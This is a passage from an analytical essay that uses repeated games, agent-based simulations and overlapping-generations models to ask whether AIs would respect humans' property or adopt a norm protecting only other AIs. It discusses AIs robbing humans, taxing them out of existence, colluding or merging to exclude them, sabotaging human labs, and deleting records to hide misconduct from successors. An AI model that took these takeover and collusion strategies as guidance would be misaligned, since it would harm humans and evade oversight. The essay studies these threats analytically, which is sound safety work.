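Assadi answered that some AIs would probably lack the new ability but still do useful work, so they would have reason to fear being excluded along with the humans. Even AIs that had the ability might worry about lacking the next one. Filan agreed that it would be as odd for exactly one such leap to remain as for none. The idea of a leap best supports the case for a kind-only norm if every AI makes the leap, no human can, and the AIs expect no later leap to divide them.

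### When honesty among AIs pays

A repeated game shows what AIs would need in order to stay honest with one another after robbing humans. Suppose that cooperating with other AIs is worth *v* to an AI in every period. The AI can steal an amount *s* from another AI, but from the next period onwards nobody will cooperate with it again. Its discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, is the value it places today on receiving one unit in the next period. By stealing, it loses

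dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv / (1 − d),

so honesty pays as long as

s ≤ dv / (1 − d).

With v = 1 and d = 0.9, the limit is 9, so an AI this patient will not steal anything worth less than nine periods of cooperation. If the other AIs would catch only half of thieves, the limit drops to 4.5. Mind inspection could therefore help deter theft even if it only made thieves easier to catch.

Nothing in the inequality refers to humans. If AIs may rob humans without punishment, an AI can keep the proceeds whether or not it is honest with other AIs, so the proceeds don't affect its choice to be honest with them. Honesty among AIs can therefore be an equilibrium under the same condition whether the norm protects only AIs or humans as well. The algebra supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI could consistently respect other AIs' property but not humans' property.

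An AI that robs another AI loses at least its victim's cooperation, but a human who does no useful work has no cooperation to withdraw. A broad norm therefore requires other AIs to do all the punishing when such a human is robbed. If they would all cut off an AI that robbed humans, the broad norm is also an equilibrium for thefts up to the same limit of 9. Larger thefts would be worth committing despite that punishment.

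The AIs that carry out the punishment may also lose trade themselves. If a hundred AIs each trade equally with the other 99, an AI that refuses to deal with one thief loses about 1 per cent of its trade. If sixty AIs rob the humans together, each of the other forty would have to give up about 61 per cent. AIs could bear the loss from punishing a lone thief but might not be able to bear the loss from punishing a majority. They could threaten to cut off anyone who went on trading with the thieves, but that threat also works only if each AI expects the others to carry it out.

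People who fear unravelling can state their view in the same terms. Suppose that after excluding humans, AIs believe their own cooperation has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing for good before each new period. The value of future cooperation then falls, because 0.9*d* replaces *d* in the formula.

| Discount factor | Largest theft that does not pay if cooperation is secure | Largest theft that does not pay if cooperation might collapse |
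|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4.3 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 8.2 |

If the added chance of collapse is 10 per cent, thefts worth between 4.3 and 9 become worthwhile for an AI with a discount factor of 0.9. If some AIs commit them, the others will have good reason to expect a collapse. The added risk has the largest effect on very patient AIs, because their honesty depends most on the distant future. But the 10 per cent figure is invented, and defenders of a kind-only norm would put it close to zero. The formula cannot determine which estimate is right.

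### Simulated groups

Simulations can show which equilibria agents reach when nobody plans the outcome. In a 2006 model by Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod, agents with one of four visible group markers live on a grid and interact with their nearest neighbours. An agent that helps a neighbour lowers its own chance of reproducing by 0.01 and raises the neighbour's by 0.03. Each agent inherits one rule for treating its own group and another for everyone else, and its offspring appear on adjacent squares. Agents that help everyone do well briefly, but agents that help only their own group then take over and eventually make up about three-quarters of the population.

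The outcome resembles a kind-only norm, but the markers may not be responsible for the cooperation. Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011) attributed the cooperation to children living near their parents. A neighbour with the same marker is usually a close relative, so agents that help their own group are mostly helping others with the same inherited rules. When agents meet at random, about 86 per cent end up helping nobody and only 10 per cent help just their own group. Bausch (2015) found in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* that agents cooperate more if the model has no groups. The closest thing an AI has to a relative is a copy of itself, so the model supports a norm among copies of one system more than it supports a norm among all AIs.

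The results also change when agents can move around and remember individuals. De, Gelfand and colleagues (2015), in *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited*, added both features to the model. Some of their agents judged others by group, and the rest judged each individual by its own past behaviour. With no movement, 75 per cent of the population judged by group. Once more than 2 per cent of agents moved in each round, about 80 per cent judged by individual behaviour. Most of these played tit for tat, treating each agent as it had last treated them.

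AIs can deal with partners anywhere in the world, so they may have more in common with the mobile population. They still might not judge humans individually, because every agent in the model can help its neighbours, while humans in the scenario may have no useful help to offer. Agents that play tit for tat also ignore how a partner has treated anyone else, so an AI that robbed humans and kept its bargains with AIs would lose nothing in a population of such agents.

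Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, studied how groups divide property. In their model, two agents each demand 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a pie. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. A demand for 30 always succeeds, so demanding 50 is better on average only if there is more than a 60 per cent chance that the other agent will demand 50 or less.

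The agents start without any norm. Each remembers what its recent opponents demanded and usually makes the demand that would have done best against them, but sometimes picks at random. Half the agents carry a light marker and half a dark one. The marker does not affect ability, but agents keep track of what light and dark opponents have demanded.

In one run with fifty agents of each type, a class system appeared within 225 periods. Agents split the pie equally with their own type, but when the two types met, the dark agents took 70 percent and the light agents accepted 30. Light agents had by chance come to expect dark agents to bargain hard, so it made sense for them to give in. Dark agents then learned that bargaining hard worked. In another run, the light agents also failed to agree on a norm among themselves, while the dark agents continued to treat one another as equals. Discrimination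 against outsiders did not spread into the dominant group in either run.

Given unlimited time, equal division is the most stable outcome in this model, but reaching it could take so long that it hardly matters. Axtell and colleagues tried populations as small as ten agents of each type and still found escapes from the class system too rare to study systematically. Dessalles, Galam and Phan (2006), in *Emergence in multi-agent systems, part II*, changed the model so that agents could recognise which class was dominant, and found that the class system itself could then be among the most stable long-run outcomes. That change is relevant here because AIs would surely notice that they were the dominant class.

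This is some of the best evidence that a norm can treat insiders and outsiders differently for a long time. It is much weaker evidence about whether one exclusion leads to another, because the agents keep separate memories for each marker. When a dark agent takes the larger share from a light one, other dark agents therefore have no way to infer that it might treat them the same way. Hammond and Axelrod's agents likewise inherit separate rules for their own group and for outsiders. People who expect the norm to unravel think that AIs would carry lessons from one group to the other, but both models assume that agents can't do this. The bargainers also don't expel anyone. The light agents keep getting 30 per cent of every pie, while humans might fare far worse.

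### Taxing humans out of existence

AIs might be able to get rid of human owners without breaking any rule about property. If AIs could vote and outnumbered humans a thousand to one, they could pass taxes that humans were unable to pay, without having to mention humans in the law.

Suppose an AI business could earn 50 a year from the plot under somebody's house, which makes the plot worth 1,000 at an interest rate of 5 per cent. The legislature then imposes a land tax of 40 a year, based on the plot's most profitable use. The owner has an income of 10 a year, so they can't pay the tax and have to sell. But a buyer would now earn only 10 a year from the land after tax, and so would pay only 200 for it. If an AI owned the plot next door, its land would lose as much value. But if the government spent the revenue on power stations and data centres, the AI would get much of its money back in services,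 and the human might get nothing.

Shares would be no safer. If investments return 3 per cent a year and the government taxes wealth at 5 per cent, a fortune halves in about 34 years even if its owner spends nothing. An AI could replace the loss from its wages, while a human with no wages would get steadily poorer.

Such taxes might not frighten AIs as an open robbery would. Governments often change tax rates, and owners don't usually conclude that property rights have ended. The AIs would not visibly abandon the humans on any particular day, so a later plotter would find it harder to cite the event as an example. A tax bill can also go through a legislature in public, whereas the plotter in the hundred-agent example had to recruit a majority in secret.

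However, a tax on everyone without wages would also hit retired AIs. Any AI that expected to become obsolete would have the same reason to oppose the tax as to oppose openly seizing property from those who are no longer useful. The legislature could exempt retired AIs, but the law would then single out humans almost as openly as confiscating their property would.

It could avoid this by taxing things that only humans need. Heavy taxes on farmland and drinking water would fall mainly on humans, and no AI would have to worry about paying them in retirement. This may be the safest way for AIs to exclude humans while still protecting one another. But AIs running on old hardware might notice that a tax on inefficient chips could exclude them in the same way.

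## Whether a dominant AI has reason to fear its successors' imitation

The plots described so far all needed accomplices. The robbers in the hundred-agent example needed a majority, and AIs that taxed humans out of existence would need votes. A dominant AI, meaning an AI or a group acting as one that has more power than all other agents combined, needs no accomplices. Assadi makes an exception for it because it has no recruits who could report it and, after robbing humans, no partners left whose trust it could lose.

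However, a more capable successor could one day displace the dominant AI and treat it as it had treated humans. An AI that expected this might spare humans to set an example. Whether it has reason to do so depends on where the successor would come from and why the successor would care about the example.

### How one AI could come to need nobody

An AI might pull ahead of the others. Assadi's estimate of the chance of a software intelligence explosion relies on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. The main quantity in the model, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, which produces an explosion, whereas progress slows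 down if *r* is below 1.

Assadi thinks there is perhaps an even chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent AI research, though the estimates are very noisy. Assadi's final figure is much lower, between 5 and 10 per cent, because recent gains came while the supply of chips and data was also growing, and in an explosion there would be no time to build more chips. The size of this reduction is a judgement rather than a calculation, and somebody who made a smaller allowance for chips and data could easily end up at 25 per cent.

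Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs of similar strength might also avoid wasteful competition by building a single successor to represent their combined goals, or by fusing their minds. Suppose one AI has 60 per cent of all power, another has 40 per cent, and a war would destroy a fifth of everything they are fighting over. If each AI's chance of winning matches its share of power, fighting would give them an expected 48 and 32 per cent of the original total. A joint successor that served their goals in the ratio 60 to 40 would be better for both. Humans with no power would get nothing from this deal unless one of the AIs cared about them.

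A merger would also remove the restraint that many AIs place on one another. Yudkowsky and Soares count any amount of machinery as a single AI if it does not seriously compete with itself, so a million copies with the same aim count as one. They don't predict that one AI will end up in charge. They consider it a hard call, and think that uncertainty is already a bad start for a plan that depends on AIs struggling to coordinate.

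In the AXRP interview, Assadi dismissed the idea of fusing minds. Engineers can average the parameters of two models, but Assadi knew of nobody who did so in a working product and couldn't see why anyone would. That is a fair objection to averaging, but two AIs could instead train a new system on agreed goals. The more serious obstacles are that the new system might contain a hidden back door or might not pursue those goals.

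### Designing a successor

A dominant AI that wants a system more capable than itself has to build it. The obvious plan is to give the new system the right goals, rather than to treat humans well and hope that the new system follows the example. Conventions are for agents that cannot control one another, so an AI that can choose its successor's goals does not need them.

The legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that AIs could control their successors so easily. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that an AI has the same reasons as humans to fear a more capable AI, because the usual argument for that fear doesn't depend on the system's makers being human. The argument is that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, that most goals give it reasons to seek resources and protect itself, and that nobody knows how to align it, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals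 its makers intend.

Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger system to collect steel for it. The new system starts taking apart the computers its maker runs on, because they contain steel. Giving the new system its maker's objective may not help, because if that objective rewards each AI only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two systems would compete.

The two AIs could share the same objective and still want different things. Perhaps the first earned its rewards in training by bending metal, and came to care about bending for its own sake. Its successor, trained on the same rewards, might discover that casting is quicker and come to care about that instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would regard it as a dangerous failure. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment that Salib cites, an AI was rewarded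 only for opening chests, in a virtual world where keys were scarcer than chests. When the researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key it could find before opening the last chest.

That experiment shows that a simple system can learn the wrong goal, but a far more capable AI might still be able to prevent this in a system it built. Salib's argument holds only if the AI is roughly as bad as people are at reading a network's goals from its parameters. But the AI would need to be very good at this to stay safe for long. Assadi expects values to drift over many generations of AIs, even if the early ones are well aligned, because neither brains nor neural networks store their values in a separate place. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing its goals on intact, the chance that they survived fourteen generations would be slightly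 under half.

On Salib's account, an AI's willingness to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities:

1. improving itself;
2. recognising the danger from an improved system that it has not aligned;
3. aligning such a system.

A dominant AI has no reason to pause if it can align improved systems before it recognises that a stronger agent may have different goals. If it recognises this danger and can improve itself, but cannot yet align the result, it stops. Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger first, then learn to improve themselves, and only then learn to align what they build. Recognising the danger requires little more than understanding that goals may differ, while self-improvement also requires a command of AI research. Alignment should come last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than one that is both capable and aligned.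 Humans fit this pattern, since ordinary filmgoers understand the danger, few people can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment.

Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, at least if AIs can influence it. AIs might even sabotage human laboratories to stop them from building something stronger. This prediction concerns AIs that are free to refuse, so an AI that helps to build its successor because its developers told it to does not refute it.

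### When an example could help

Salib explains why a dominant AI would have reason to fear its successors, but this does not yet give it a reason to spare humans. If the AI can align its successor, it can arrange its own protection directly. Salib notes that it might even gladly accept being replaced by a system that perfectly shared its highest priorities. If the AI cannot align its successor, the successor may not care about precedent. For example, the steel collector in Salib's story wants steel, and checking whether its maker had been kind to humans would not get it more steel.

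A dominant AI can also decline to build a successor, and it may be powerful enough to stop everyone else from building one. No later AI would then exist to imitate its treatment of humans.

That leaves a middle case, where an example could help because the AI can neither rely on alignment nor prevent a stronger AI from arising. It might have sent copies of itself to places too distant to supervise, where they went on developing. Or it might share its lead with a few other AIs, each of which would rather nobody built a successor but fears that somebody will. Salib thinks such arms races might have two equilibria, one in which everyone builds and one in which no one does. An AI might also mistakenly believe that it had aligned its successor, but it would then see no need to set an example.

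The successor must also have its own reason to care about the past. It could have one without feeling gratitude or disapproval, if it expects an even stronger AI to displace it and wants that AI to see that it treated its predecessor according to the rule. So the middle case needs a chain of AIs, each of which expects another to follow.

### A chain of generations

Suppose that AIs come to power one after another. Each finds a weaker predecessor, which in the first AI's case is humanity, and chooses whether to spare it or take everything it has. Sparing it costs the AI an amount *c*. Later, a stronger AI makes the same choice about the AI that chose. Survival at that point is worth *b*, which the AI discounts by *d*, as in the earlier repeated game. Let *q* be the chance that the successor counts harm to humans against the AI, so that it would spare the AI if the AI had spared humans and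 destroy it otherwise. Sparing humans pays if

dqb ≥ c, which is the same as q ≥ c / (db).

With c = 1, d = 0.9 and b = 20, the threshold is 1/18, or about 0.06. With b = 2, it is about 0.56. If an AI puts a high value on its later survival, a slight chance that successors will judge it by what it did to humans is enough. Otherwise, the AI has to think this more likely than not.

In this model, the dilemma about alignment limits *q*. A successor whose decision to spare or destroy the AI doesn't depend on what the AI had done adds nothing to *q*. Suppose the AI thinks its alignment work has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and that an unaligned successor has a 20 per cent chance of judging it by its treatment of humans. Then *q* is 0.1, which is high enough when b = 20 but far too low when b = 2.

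A lot depends on how much larger *b* is than *c*. Suppose an AI wants as many paper clips as possible and values each equally. It loses as many by leaving humans a given amount of resources as it would later gain by keeping the same amount itself, so *b* equals *c*, and *q* would have to be above 1.1, which is impossible. The same AI might do better if the economy grew and later AIs left their predecessors more resources. But the example mainly appeals to AIs that care about surviving, or about keeping some modest project going, and that would gain comparatively little from owning everything else.

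A long reign also weakens the incentive. If the AI discounts the future by 1 per cent a year and expects to rule for a century, *d* is about 0.37, and the threshold for b = 20 rises from 0.06 to 0.14.

Punishment is easier in a chain of successors than in a society of equals. Among equals, AIs that refuse to trade with thieves lose business, but a successor that destroys its predecessor keeps everything the predecessor owned. An AI can therefore readily believe that its successor will punish it, but has more reason to doubt that its successor will ever spare anyone.

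### Starting the norm with the first AI

Economists have a well-studied version of this problem in which the young support the old. *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations* (Prescott and Ríos-Rull, 2000) describes a game that Peter Hammond devised in 1975. Each person lives for two periods, with 3 units of goods when young and 1 when old, and when young may give some of the 3 to whoever is then old. The old can only accept. In the paper's example, a person's welfare is the sum of the logarithms of what they consume in the two periods, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the product of the two amounts. Someone who gives 1 when young and receives 1 when old consumes 2 in each period, for a product of 4. That is better than neither giving nor receiving, which means consuming 3 and then 1, for a product of 3.

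Giving nothing and giving 1 are both equilibria. If nobody else will ever give, a person who gives is poorer for it. If each person gives 1 as long as everyone before them did, and nothing otherwise, anyone who refuses loses their support in old age. The same rule can sustain gifts of 2, which leave the first old person much richer and everyone else no better off than with no gifts.

"Spare those who spared" can be an equilibrium among AIs for the same reason. For the rule to work, AIs must be able to punish offenders without becoming offenders themselves. Humans could start in good standing, and an agent could be in good standing if it had spared every predecessor in good standing. If the first AI robbed humans, it would lose its standing, and its successor could then rob it and still expect protection.

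However, the kind-only norm, "spare AIs that spared AIs", is an equilibrium too. From the second AI onwards, it gives each AI the same incentives as before, but the first AI has no AI predecessor to spare, so it gives up nothing. If successors are certain to follow whichever rule is in force, then when b = 20 the first AI gets 18 − 1 = 17 by sparing humans under the broad norm and 18 under the kind-only norm. When b = 2, it gets 0.8 and 1.8. The first AI would therefore prefer the kind-only norm. Fear of its successors would lead it to spare humans only if it expected those successors to adopt the broad norm.

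General results about long-lived institutions don't settle whether a dominant AI has reason to fear its successors' imitation. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, shows that members with finite careers cooperate more when the organisation itself has no end date, and that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. An AI that has just taken power resembles a young worker, because it makes a sacrifice now for support that it will need later. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proves that agents with finite lives can sustain approximately any mutually beneficial outcome if they live and overlap for long enough. Long overlaps give the old time to reward and punish the young. If an AI overtook its predecessor in a few days, the predecessor would have hardly any time to do either.

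### Starting the norm again

Prescott and Ríos-Rull think that equilibria like the constant gift of 1 assume too much, because any generation can start the scheme again. A young person who is supposed to give 1 could keep all 3, declare a new scheme and collect 1 from the next generation. This person would consume 3 when young and 2 when old, a product of 6, instead of 2 in each period, a product of 4. Prescott and Ríos-Rull call this moving to another island, but explain that it just means ostracising the old. If one generation could succeed at this, so could the next, and no generation would ever support the one before it.

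If the first AI robs humans and then announces a norm that protects only AIs, it sets an example its successor can copy. If the successor accepts that a norm can begin with whoever is in power, it can rob the first AI and announce a norm that begins with itself. This is a serious problem for an AI that hopes to benefit from the norm. People who think the norm would last can reply that "AIs" is a natural place for a norm to begin, while "AIs from the second one onwards" is not. The model cannot settle this, because it contains no information about which starting points stand out.

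Prescott and Ríos-Rull's own solution is to increase the gifts gradually. The first gift is 1/3, the second is 1/2, the third is 3/5, and gift number *t* is t / (t + 2), which approaches 1. Under this schedule everyone's product is exactly 4. For example, the generation that gives 1/3 and receives 1/2 consumes 8/3 and 3/2. Nobody gains by starting again, because a founder receives only 1/3.

A similar schedule would remove the incentive for AIs to start again. Suppose an AI can leave its predecessor any fraction of full protection, with costs and benefits proportional to that fraction, and that later AIs treat anyone who starts again as a founder. The highest protection that humans, the original founders, can have without tempting an AI to start again is 1 − c / (db). The table shows the protection each generation then receives from the next, with c = 1 and d = 0.9.

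| Generation receiving protection | When b = 20 | When b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 94% | 44% |
| First AI | 99.7% | 69% |
| Second AI | almost 100% | 83% |
| Third AI | almost 100% | 90% |

In the right-hand column, a first AI that left humans nothing would gain 0.44 now. But its successor would treat it as a founder and leave it 44 per cent instead of 69, a loss equal to that gain once the first AI discounts the future. Humans might therefore keep more under a norm that promised them less, because if they demanded full protection when AIs put a low value on later survival, the first AI would do better to start again and leave them nothing.

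One obvious weakness of this solution is that it works only for things that can be divided. An AI can leave humans 44 per cent of their land, but it cannot divide a person's life in the same way. Another is that successive AIs would have to expect one another to follow an intricate schedule. Schelling's work on limits suggests that "everything" and "nothing" are much easier to agree on than 44, 69 and 83 per cent.

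### What successors can find out

An AI's example affects its successors only if they learn about it. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, finds that even mild limits on what people know about the past can undermine gifts from the young to the old. Under these limits, no equilibrium in which everyone acts predictably can sustain the gifts. Equilibria in which people sometimes choose at random can sustain them, but these equilibria do not survive small random changes in people's preferences.

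Partial knowledge is a problem in a chain of AIs. Suppose the third AI can see that the second destroyed the first, but not whether the first had robbed humans. If the third punishes the second, AIs will be afraid to punish real offenders. If it doesn't, an AI could destroy an innocent predecessor and escape punishment by claiming to enforce the rule.

A dominant AI would be unusually well placed to exploit such gaps because it would control most of the records. It could delete the evidence or write a history in which the humans attacked first. A far more capable successor might work out what had happened, but the dominant AI would not know in advance whether its successor could. Living humans would be better evidence of restraint than any document, since keeping them alive takes real resources and a successor could talk to them.

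### The last generation

If the AIs all know which generation will be the last, neither norm survives. The last AI has no successor to impress, so it gains nothing by sparing its predecessor. The second-last AI knows it will get no protection whatever it does, so it has no reason to spare its own predecessor. The same reasoning applies to each earlier AI, back to the first AI and the humans. Game theorists call this backward induction. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, applies it to competition between firms, where repetition makes so little difference that economists call the result the chainstore paradox. The chapter does not treat an infinite horizon as a satisfactory solution. In the chain of AIs, an infinite horizon would leave both norms as equilibria without determining which one the AIs follow.

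Uncertainty about which AI will be the last can help sustain the norm. If *s* is the chance that another successor will come, sparing pays when dsqb ≥ c. With c = 1, d = 0.9, b = 20 and q = 0.2, an AI should spare its predecessor as long as *s* is at least 0.28. But suppose everyone knows that *s* will have fallen below 0.28 by the fiftieth generation. The fiftieth AI will then not spare its predecessor. The forty-ninth, expecting this, will not spare its own, and so on back to the first, just as if the fiftieth were certain to be the last. So besides being unsure when progress will end, the AIs must be unable to name a generation by which it will almost certainly have ended.

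Filan's point that AI design may one day reach a physical limit weakens the argument more for a dominant AI than for AIs in an economy of many, because a dominant AI would not lose its power through a change in fashion. The limit may be very far off, as Filan and Assadi both thought, and AIs may have no idea when they will reach it. But an AI close to the limit would have much less reason to set an example than an early one.

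Even the last AI could in principle expect to be judged by alien civilisations or their AIs, if it thought it would meet them and they would ask how it had treated its creators. But they would find this hard to check from a distance, and might not care.

### Teaching by example

In all these models, an AI spares its predecessor because it expects something in return. Its example might also change what its successors want. Cox and Stark, in *On the Demand for Grandchildren*, argue that people look after their parents partly so that their own children will learn to do the same for them. They use this "demonstration effect" to explain why parents help adult children with the down payment on a house. The help encourages the adult children to have children, and people treat their parents better when they have children to set an example for.

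A norm that worked this way could survive the last-generation problem. A child who has learned to want to care for old people will do so even if nobody will ever care for them in turn. A dominant AI could try something similar by sparing humans and training its successor on the record of its having done so.

But an AI that could shape its successor's wants this well could presumably rob humans and still teach its successor to protect old AIs. Sparing humans as an example would help only if the successor learned more reliably from conduct than from instructions. Goal misgeneralisation gives some reason to think it might. Suppose a successor is taught to protect its maker, using a record that shows its maker destroying the humans who built it. The successor might conclude that it should protect only whoever is still in charge. If its maker had spared humans after overtaking them, the record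 would fit that conclusion less well.

The demonstration effect also depends on successors being inclined to learn from how their predecessor treated humans. In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but the young care for their parents in only a few species. They trace the human habit to long childhoods, life in large groups, and grandparents' help with raising children, and expect none of these conditions to hold for AIs. They are arguing against the hope that AIs will treat humans as parents, but AIs built by other AIs would also lack this history. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that did acquire some love for its parents would probably have a distorted version of it, and might freeze them in amber or keep them alive against their will, which an older AI might dislike as much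 as humans would.

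## Which boundary agents would expect each other to observe

A chain of AIs could sustain a rule of sparing everyone, a rule of sparing only AIs, or one of many narrower rules. Which rule the AIs followed would depend on which boundary each expected the others to observe. Agents can agree on a boundary more easily if they think of it unprompted, if no other boundary comes to mind as readily, and if everyone can tell who is inside it.

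### Six candidates and three awkward owners

Most owners would be easy to classify, but suppose somebody threatens the property of three who would be hard to classify. Lee is an upload of a retired surgeon. Maria is a woman whose implant does most of her reasoning. Northline is a shipping company in which humans hold 40 per cent of the shares and AIs do all the work. The table shows how they would fare under six possible boundaries.

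| Who is inside | Rival versions of the rule | How easy it is to check | Lee, Maria and Northline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | Few, apart from a lower limit | Easy except near the limit | All inside |
| Agents that can reciprocate | Several, depending on what counts as reciprocating | Needs a record of dealings | Northline inside, Lee and Maria probably |
| AIs | One obvious version until hybrids are common | Easy except for hybrids | All unclear |
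| AIs that coordinate unusually well | One for every level of skill | Needs tests | All unclear |
| The economically useful | Many, though "earns nothing" stands out | Easy, but the answer changes | Northline inside, Lee outside, Maria unclear |
| One AI and its copies | One for each AI system | Easy until copies diverge | All outside |

"All agents" is the simplest boundary. Humans are well above any lower limit that humans would set for what counts as an agent, but AIs might set a higher one. "Agents that can reciprocate" sounds almost as simple but means different things to different people. For example, someone who lives on dividends can keep a promise but may have no useful work to offer and no way to retaliate.

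A norm that protects only "one AI and its copies" is clear, but every system would prefer to be the one protected. If ten systems are equally common and each backs its own copies, each version of the norm has the support of only a tenth of the AIs. This boundary could become focal only if one system far outnumbered the others or was strong enough not to need their support.

How well "AIs" works as a boundary depends on how many hybrids there are. Suppose two AIs agree about every ordinary human and every ordinary AI, but each tosses its own coin to classify each hybrid. On average they will disagree about half the hybrids, which is 1 per cent of owners if hybrids are 2 per cent of owners, and 20 per cent if hybrids are 40 per cent. In the second case, a plotter could no longer be sure whom the others would defend.

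Mixed organisations blur the line between humans and AIs less than hybrids do. Northline's share register shows which owners are human, so AIs that wanted to rob only humans could cancel the humans' 40 per cent and leave the AI shareholders richer. This would be harder if the register did not record whether an owner was human. The company mainly blurs loyalties, because its AI managers have worked for human shareholders for years.

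### Assadi's three rivals

Guive Assadi considers three of these boundaries as possible replacements for existing property law: rights for a single superintelligence, rights for AIs with superhuman coordination, and rights for all AIs because they are AIs.

Assadi thinks it unlikely that one AI would pull ahead of everyone else quickly, as a single superintelligence would have to. Assadi also doesn't expect a single moment when AIs go from being too primitive to take part in the economy to being too advanced to benefit from it, because their skills are so uneven. Today's particular gaps will close, but the argument requires only that skills stay uneven while AIs are acquiring property.

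Assadi argues that the boundary based on coordination would be hard to use if there were many kinds of AIs with different levels of skill. Suppose their scores on some test of coordination run from 50 to 100. An AI that scores 70 would accept a cut-off of 70 but not 71, and each of the others would likewise reject any cut-off above its own score. Schelling's negotiator faces the same problem at 49 per cent.

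The AIs would not need to agree on an exact cut-off if there were a gap between their scores and those of humans. If every AI scored above 90 and every human below 40, for example, any cut-off between 40 and 90 would pick out the same group. "Good at coordinating" and "AI" would then describe the same group, and each description would reinforce the other. Assadi's objection therefore depends on there being weak AIs or augmented humans whose scores fill the gap.

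The third rival is the kind-only norm. Assadi observes that most ways of dividing the world, even natural ones, don't lead to war, and that the wars that do result are rarely wars of extermination. It's also unclear why the sides would be AIs and humans rather than several mixed coalitions or, once humans are obsolete, several AI-only coalitions. The culture of current AIs also doesn't seem alien to Assadi, who feels much closer in values to most leading models than to the average person, and cannot name a politician whose moral reasoning seems as good as that of Claude, Anthropic's model.

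One person's agreement with a chatbot is weak evidence about how AIs would behave if they could seize human wealth. The point about coalitions is stronger, because AIs that mostly fight other AIs would want human allies, at least while humans had something to contribute. But it doesn't apply to a seizure without fighting, since AIs could have many rivalries among themselves and still agree that none of them has to defend humans.

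Assadi warns that denying AIs rights would unite them against humans, drawing on the history of slave revolts, in which rebels often killed free people indiscriminately. Jean-Jacques Dessalines, the first emperor of independent Haiti, ordered the killing of all the French there in 1804. If all AIs lack rights and all humans have them, the law itself makes "AIs against humans" the salient division, because each AI can tell from the law who its allies are.

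Legal theory gives this some support. McAdams and Nadler argue in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* that a law can change behaviour just by making one outcome salient, apart from any punishment it threatens or respect it commands. This also counts against giving humans and AIs separate laws, which could make the division between them salient. But equal rights would remove only one cause of the division. "AI" would remain a common word with a fairly clear meaning, and AIs could still use it to draw a boundary if they had another reason to want one.

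### Critch's case for the widest boundary

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that agents looking for a common rule would tend towards a much wider one. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, from 2026, Critch imagines putting a question to members of every kind of civilisation that might exist: is stealing good or bad? They cannot confer, they must choose one of the two answers, and all of them are trying to give the most common answer. Critch defines stealing, roughly, as taking an agent's resources without permission in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. The argument for "bad" has four steps:

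1. Any agent or group that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay where it put them, so a norm against stealing is easy to justify.
2. A norm in favour of stealing is hard to justify, because every part of the civilisation would have to spend heavily on guarding against every other part.
3. Very different minds could notice this asymmetry, because the argument is short and uses only general ideas.
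4. Each respondent expects the others to notice it, so "bad" becomes the obvious answer to give.

The norm also applies at every scale of organisation, which Critch calls scale invariance. Chemical pathways inside a cell must not interfere with one another too much, and the same holds for people in a town, nations on a planet and civilisations in a galaxy. Groups that follow the norm can combine into larger groups that follow it too. Critch expects civilisations that follow it to grow larger, so they would supply more of the respondents.

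Critch applies the method directly to the kind-only norm and concludes that it would be bad to "irrevocably exclude" a class such as humans or AIs from the agents one might cooperate with. Critch deliberately leaves the detailed argument to readers of the essay. Critch also considers provisional caution in choosing partners good, so AIs could exclude humans "for now" and cite caution as the reason.

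Critch's definition of stealing has a similar gap. It excludes stable predation and parasitism because everyone already expects them. AIs that seized human property would upset expectations, so they would be stealing. But a generation later, nobody would expect humans to own anything, and taking what they had gathered since might no longer count as stealing. As with the farmer and the hen, the argument is therefore stronger against the switch to a kind-only norm than against the norm once established.

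### Insiders, outsiders and coding agents

One reader who commented on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* objected that asking whether stealing is good or bad lumps together stealing from insiders and stealing from outsiders. A civilisation that robs outsiders might agree that "bad" is the expected answer and still find the question unnatural. If asked about the two separately, it would expect everyone to say that stealing from insiders is bad and that stealing from outsiders is good.

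Critch replied that stealing between groups is still stealing, only at a larger scale. The groups belong to a larger system, which can flourish through trade or perish through internal strife. Critch conceded that if the question were whether it is better to steal from outsiders or insiders, the expected answer might be "outsiders", because groups deal with outsiders less often. The reader found this scale invariance plausible but pointed out that law enforcement is harder at larger scales, so tribes and nations may stay stuck in conflicts that individuals would escape.

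The reply works well for two groups that can help or harm each other, but less well for humans who have nothing to sell and cannot fight, because the larger system would lose little besides those humans by excluding them. Another reader proposed that agents would expect each other to call exploiting powerless beings "good". Critch doubted this, because beings generally want insurance against becoming powerless, but was less confident here than about the verdict on stealing. The insurance argument is Assadi's argument from obsolescence at a larger scale, and it fails for agents that do not expect to become weak.

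The computer engineer Wei Dai, who often runs teams of AI coding agents, raised a different objection. Dai routinely "kills" agents that go wrong and "steals" the resources allocated to them, and the agents do the same to their own sub-agents. A civilisation in which countless agents all serve the goals of one central superintelligence might think stealing is good, because waiting for permission wastes resources, or the question might never come up. Dai concluded that "stealing is bad" stands out to humans for two contingent reasons: they can't give one another the same values, and they can't create a loyal new agent to make full use of whatever they seize.

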